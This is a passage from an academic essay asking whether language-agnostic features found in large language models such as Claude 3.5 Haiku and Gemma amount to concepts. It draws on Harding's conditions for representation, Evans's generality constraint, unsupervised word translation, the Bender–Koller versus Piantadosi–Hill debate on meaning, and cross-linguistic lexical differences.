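Harding regards these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

Carrying information is the easiest condition to test. If a probe can predict the property from the activations on new examples, the activations carry information about it. Karne's features meet this condition, but so would many other things. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that smoke carries information about fire and thermometers carry information about temperature. If carrying information were enough for representation, there would be no special obstacle to language models representing the world.

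To test whether a model uses information about a property, researchers reduce that information, leave the rest of the model's state unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in a way specific to the property. Suppose a model is continuing "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. Removing information about singular and plural should make the two words about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention has damaged something else.

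The features that distinguish Swedish from Nynorsk in Gemma 3 4B carry information but fail this test, at least where Qian and Scherrer tried it, because changing them hardly ever changed the output language. The swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku do much better, since they changed the answer in the intended way and kept it in the right language. However, Harding recommends the smallest change that has the desired effect, and the synonym features had to reach six times their normal strength. So large a change could easily alter other information in the same state. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) also separates information from use. It identifies 22 recurring translation features in each of two Gemma models, and tests whether a feature for starting a translation still has its effect when the prompt, source and target languages change.

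Misrepresentation matters because it can explain a model's mistakes. Harding imagines BERT rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because an internal state wrongly marks "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, researchers would correct that state, change nothing else, and see whether BERT accepts the sentence.

Harrasse and colleagues ran a similar experiment for a different purpose. Their model trained on 90% English text could not give the opposite of "men" in Arabic until the researchers added features for men and women that were active in most other languages. Whether the model had misrepresented the Arabic word depends on how one defines the task, because Harding's conditions apply to a particular set of inputs. If the task is to find opposites in all five languages, the features carry information about men and women, so their inactivity on the Arabic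 prompt looks like an error. But if the task covers only Arabic, the features may carry no information at all, in which case the model has no representation that could be wrong.

The same choice affects how to interpret miss rates. A feature that doesn't activate on a Cyrillic sentence makes an error only if its function includes responding to Cyrillic text. Counting the inactivity as an error therefore assumes that the feature should work in every script, which is part of what the experiment is supposed to test.

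*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that conditions tied to one task make claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. This is a serious problem for language-agnostic features, which are interesting because they might do the same job in many tasks and languages. The paper also drops the misrepresentation condition, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers that condition redundant for its own purposes. Without it, the size features in Claude come close to qualifying as representations for the task of finding opposites.

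### Combining concepts freely

Some states meet Harding's conditions without being concepts in any ordinary sense. To locate a sound, for example, the brain has to take account of the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. According to *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (Grzankowski, 2022), the philosopher Gareth Evans accepted that the brain represents both quantities, but saw no reason why it should also be able to represent the speed of light or the distance between anything else. By contrast, someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. Evans's generality constraint says that anyone who has concepts can recombine them in this way. But a creature might have a detector for hawks diving on beetles and none for beetles diving on hawks.

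The swaps of operation, operand and language in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a small test of this kind. Two operations (opposite and synonym), two operands ("small" and "hot") and three languages give 12 combinations. Lindsey and colleagues covered nine of them by changing one part at a time. The other three, a synonym of "hot" in each language, would require changing the operation and the operand together.

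Even nine is too high a count, because English "large" and French "grand" express the same content, so changing the output language doesn't produce a new thought. Leaving language aside, there are four combinations, and the experiments cover three. The phrase "the opposite of small" also can't be true or false, unlike the thoughts in Evans's examples. Researchers could run a larger test with ten relations and 100 adjectives, using a few of the 1,000 combinations to find the features and the rest to test them.

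The generality constraint is also about what a thinker can do, whereas in these experiments the researchers recombined the parts. Claude can presumably name a synonym of "hot" when asked for one in French, but a correct answer wouldn't show that it uses the same parts as in other combinations. The swaps provide evidence about the parts, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show that how many combinations a thinker must be able to form depends on how one reads Evans. His official statement covers every property the thinker has a conception of, but he conceded that the constraint may be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". He also allowed restrictions on what can sensibly go together, so a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime.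 Carruthers requires only some recombinations, and *The generality of particular thought* also argues for a weak version of the constraint. The features in Claude might already meet Carruthers's requirement, but three combinations out of four fall far short of Evans's official version. Clapp and Duhau warn that very strong readings may exclude normal human beings and that very weak ones are almost trivial.

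Success on a few combinations also doesn't reliably predict success on others. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) retested a 2023 neural network that Lake and Baroni had presented as able to recombine words systematically. The network failed on some artificial languages whose rules differed only slightly from the original ones. The study doesn't concern features, but it gives researchers a good reason to test combinations they did not choose in advance.

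Clapp and Duhau also discuss Elisabeth Camp's proposal that a thinker must be able to have a thought independently of any particular stimulus. Claude's features for largeness meet this requirement to a small degree, since they fire even though the prompt contains no word for "large". Evans himself held that concepts are abilities, not symbols. On his view, a feature could at most help give a model the ability to think about size, so the feature itself would not be a concept.

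### Matching two languages by their statistics

A sceptic can accept the results of all these experiments and still deny that shared features show any grasp of what words refer to. The strongest argument for this comes from research on word vectors, which are much simpler than large language models. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) built bilingual dictionaries without using translated text or the spelling of words.

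They started with a vector of 300 numbers for each word, learned from the contexts in which the word appears in its own language's Wikipedia. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Conneau and colleagues then looked for a rotation W that would lay the cloud of English vectors over the cloud for another language. They trained one network to tell rotated English vectors from real vectors of the other language, and adjusted W to make this as hard as possible. Next, they took common words that were each other's closest match and calculated the rotation that fitted these pairs best:

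W = the rotation that minimises ‖WX − Y‖

Here the columns of X are the English vectors, and the columns of Y are the vectors of their presumed translations. To translate a new word, they rotated its vector and picked the closest word in the other language, after correcting for words that lie close to many others.

The test used 1,500 words per language pair, with 200,000 candidate translations for each. The table compares the results with those of a rotation calculated from a 5,000-word dictionary.

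| From English to | Correct without a dictionary | Correct with a dictionary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

Four words are enough to illustrate why this works. Suppose that these are the similarities between four English words and between four Finnish ones (the numbers are invented):

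| English pair | Similarity | Finnish pair | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat, dog | 0.80 | kissa, koira | 0.79 |
| bread, milk | 0.70 | leipä, maito | 0.68 |
| cat, milk | 0.50 | kissa, maito | 0.52 |
| dog, milk | 0.30 | koira, maito | 0.28 |
| bread, cat | 0.20 | kissa, leipä | 0.22 |
| bread, dog | 0.10 | koira, leipä | 0.09 |

There are 24 ways to pair the English words with the Finnish ones, but only one preserves the pattern. "Kissa" and "koira" must be "cat" and "dog" in some order, and "leipä" and "maito" must be "bread" and "milk" in some order. "Kissa" goes with "maito" as "cat" goes with "milk", so "kissa" is "cat" and "maito" is "milk". That leaves "koira" for "dog" and "leipä" for "bread". Someone who reads neither language could work this out without learning that any of the words refers to an animal.

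The sceptic applies the same reasoning to language models. People who speak different languages live in much the same world, so their words for dogs and milk follow similar patterns of use. A model with limited capacity can save space by storing such a pattern once. The resulting features would fire on translations, work when researchers copy them between prompts, and combine with other features. None of this requires the model to grasp that the Finnish word "koira" refers to dogs. We should expect models to share features across languages whether or not they grasp what words refer to, so shared features aren't evidence that they do.

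The results support the premise that patterns of word use are parallel across languages. Accuracy from English to Italian was 66.2% with vectors from Wikipedia, but only 45.1% with vectors from an older collection of texts. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the different texts, probably because words appear in similar contexts in Wikipedias of different languages. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, achieved competitive results without training two networks against each other. They first matched the overall spread of the two sets of vectors, then refined the word matches step by step. The success therefore depends on the similarity between the two sets of vectors and not on one training method.

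Such patterns have limits. About two-thirds of the Chinese translations were wrong. If "cat" and "dog" were equally similar to "milk" and also to "bread", two of the 24 pairings would fit the English pattern equally well. And a single vector for "spring" can't separate the season from the metal coil. But large language models learn far richer patterns, so these limits do little to support inferring reference from shared features. The sceptic's argument succeeds against that inference, but it would show that shared features aren't concepts only if having a concept required a grasp of what it refers to.

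### Form, reference and conceptual role

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that meaning does require a connection to something outside language. They define it as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only to predict text can't learn which expressions go with which intents, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intents. For example, the data may contain the sentence "Open the window!" but not the speaker's intent, which concerns a window.

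They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually takes the place of one speaker. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is and can only send a vague compliment. When she is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help.

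Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, whose answer was useless. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, which counts against the prediction that systems without access to the world must fail at such requests. But the thought experiment covers only systems trained solely to predict text, and developers also train chatbots in other ways. Bender and Koller also accept that some text contains partial links to what it is about. They argue that a model that reads only Java code can't learn what programs do, but code collections include tests that pair inputs with outputs, and a learner equipped to interpret those tests could learn part of the meaning.

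They also discuss translation systems that learn without translated text. Their conclusion would seem to be wrong if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones. They answer that accurate translation may not require understanding. They could say the same about every shared feature, since they regard similarity of meaning inside a network as only a weak reflection of meaning itself.

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. "Justice" refers to no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to anything, but both are meaningful. Postage stamps could be made of glass or consist of a barcode, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Something is a postage stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter.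 On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, as "postage stamp" does from its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers can't tell which meanings a model has from its training data or objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. As evidence, Piantadosi and Hill cite the alignment of word vectors across languages without prior knowledge of which words correspond. If the concept of a dog consists partly in its relations to cats, milk and bread, then a system that has learned those relations has learned part of the concept.

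Both sides can therefore accept the same results. Even if every translation activated exactly the same features, every feature fired whenever its concept appeared, and every swap worked, Bender and Koller could still reply that a model trained only on text had learned nothing but form. Piantadosi and Hill would see some meaning even if the results were much weaker. Feature data can help determine how closely conceptual roles match across languages, because a feature that often fails to fire on Cyrillic text plays a smaller role there. It can't establish whether conceptual role is enough for a concept. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick argues that the question is ultimately empirical and that researchers should settle it by studying representations. Such studies can establish what structure the representations have, but they won't resolve disagreements about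 which structure a concept needs. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Conceptual role theory has its own difficulty, because the relations among a model's states may not determine what those states stand for. The artificial addition languages of Riemenschneider and Frank illustrate this. If a model did nothing with numbers except add them, each state could equally well stand for its number or for double that number. Further relations, such as multiplication, can remove the ambiguity. 3 × 4 = 12, but doubling both factors gives 6 × 8 = 48, which is not double 12. Ordinary text describes an enormous number of relations, so it may leave few such ambiguities, but nobody has proved that it leaves none.

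Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts but not others. They also cite evidence that a model trained on text can recover much of the geometry of colours, and that a few examples connecting words to the world are enough to align a model's structure with the world's. Bender and Koller agree that models could learn some meaning from text combined with images or records of interaction, so the two positions are closer for models with such training than for the octopus.

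Reference may also come from the community of speakers, a reply that *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can refer to it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use, and models that learn from the community's texts may inherit the reference. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) develops a similar idea from Evans's account of naming practices, which might work without appealing to the individual speaker's intentions. If this is right, "dog" and "chien" refer to dogs whether or not a model has any shared features. A shared feature would instead matter because it lets the model treat the two words as words for the same animal.

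### When complete sharing would be a mistake

Languages divide some parts of experience differently. Russian has separate basic words for light blue (голубой) and dark blue (синий), where English has "blue". Chinese has different words for an older brother (哥哥) and a younger one (弟弟). Spanish "vergüenza" covers both shame and embarrassment. A model with exactly the same features for "blue", голубой and синий would lose a distinction that Russian speakers make every day. Yet in most experiments on shared features, researchers count more overlap between translations as a better result.

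Incomplete overlap can therefore be correct even if every feature is language-agnostic. Suppose a model has features for blue, lightness and darkness. "Blue" activates only the feature for blue, голубой activates blue and lightness, and синий activates blue and darkness. The Jaccard overlap is then 1/2 between "blue" and голубой, and 1/3 between the two Russian words. The English phrase "light blue" activates the same features as голубой, so their overlap is 1. A low overlap between two words shows that the model represents them differently, but researchers have to look at the features the words don't share to learn whether the difference is in language or meaning.

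Whether words in two languages express the same concept also depends on the theory of concepts. Russian speakers distinguish голубой (light blue) from синий (dark blue) much as English speakers distinguish blue from green, whereas English speakers consider light blue a kind of blue. If reference determines the concept, голубой and "light blue" may express the same one, since they cover roughly the same shades. They express different concepts if conceptual role determines it, and a model would be right to represent them somewhat differently. On this second view, the shifts that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in English concepts after adding a second language would be changes in the concepts themselves. Piantadosi and Hill describe a similar change in people, whose concept of water became richer when they learned that water is H₂O.

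Kinship terms can be used to test for Harding's third condition, misrepresentation. The sentence "My brother called" doesn't specify whether the brother is older or younger than the speaker, but a natural Chinese translation often must. If a feature for older brothers fires on the English sentence, the model is treating the input as if it contained information it lacks. Suppressing the feature should then bring the model's probabilities for 哥哥 (older brother) and 弟弟 (younger brother) closer together.

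Differences between languages could also help show whether a common code follows English distinctions. If it does, it should merge Russian "голубой" and "синий" but keep "shame" and "embarrassment" separate. Researchers could test this by copying the model's states for these words, or for French "léger" and "clair", into other prompts.

The extreme case is a word with no equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit". A feature for the feeling it describes could still be language-agnostic if it also fired on an English passage about someone enjoying the solitude of a forest.
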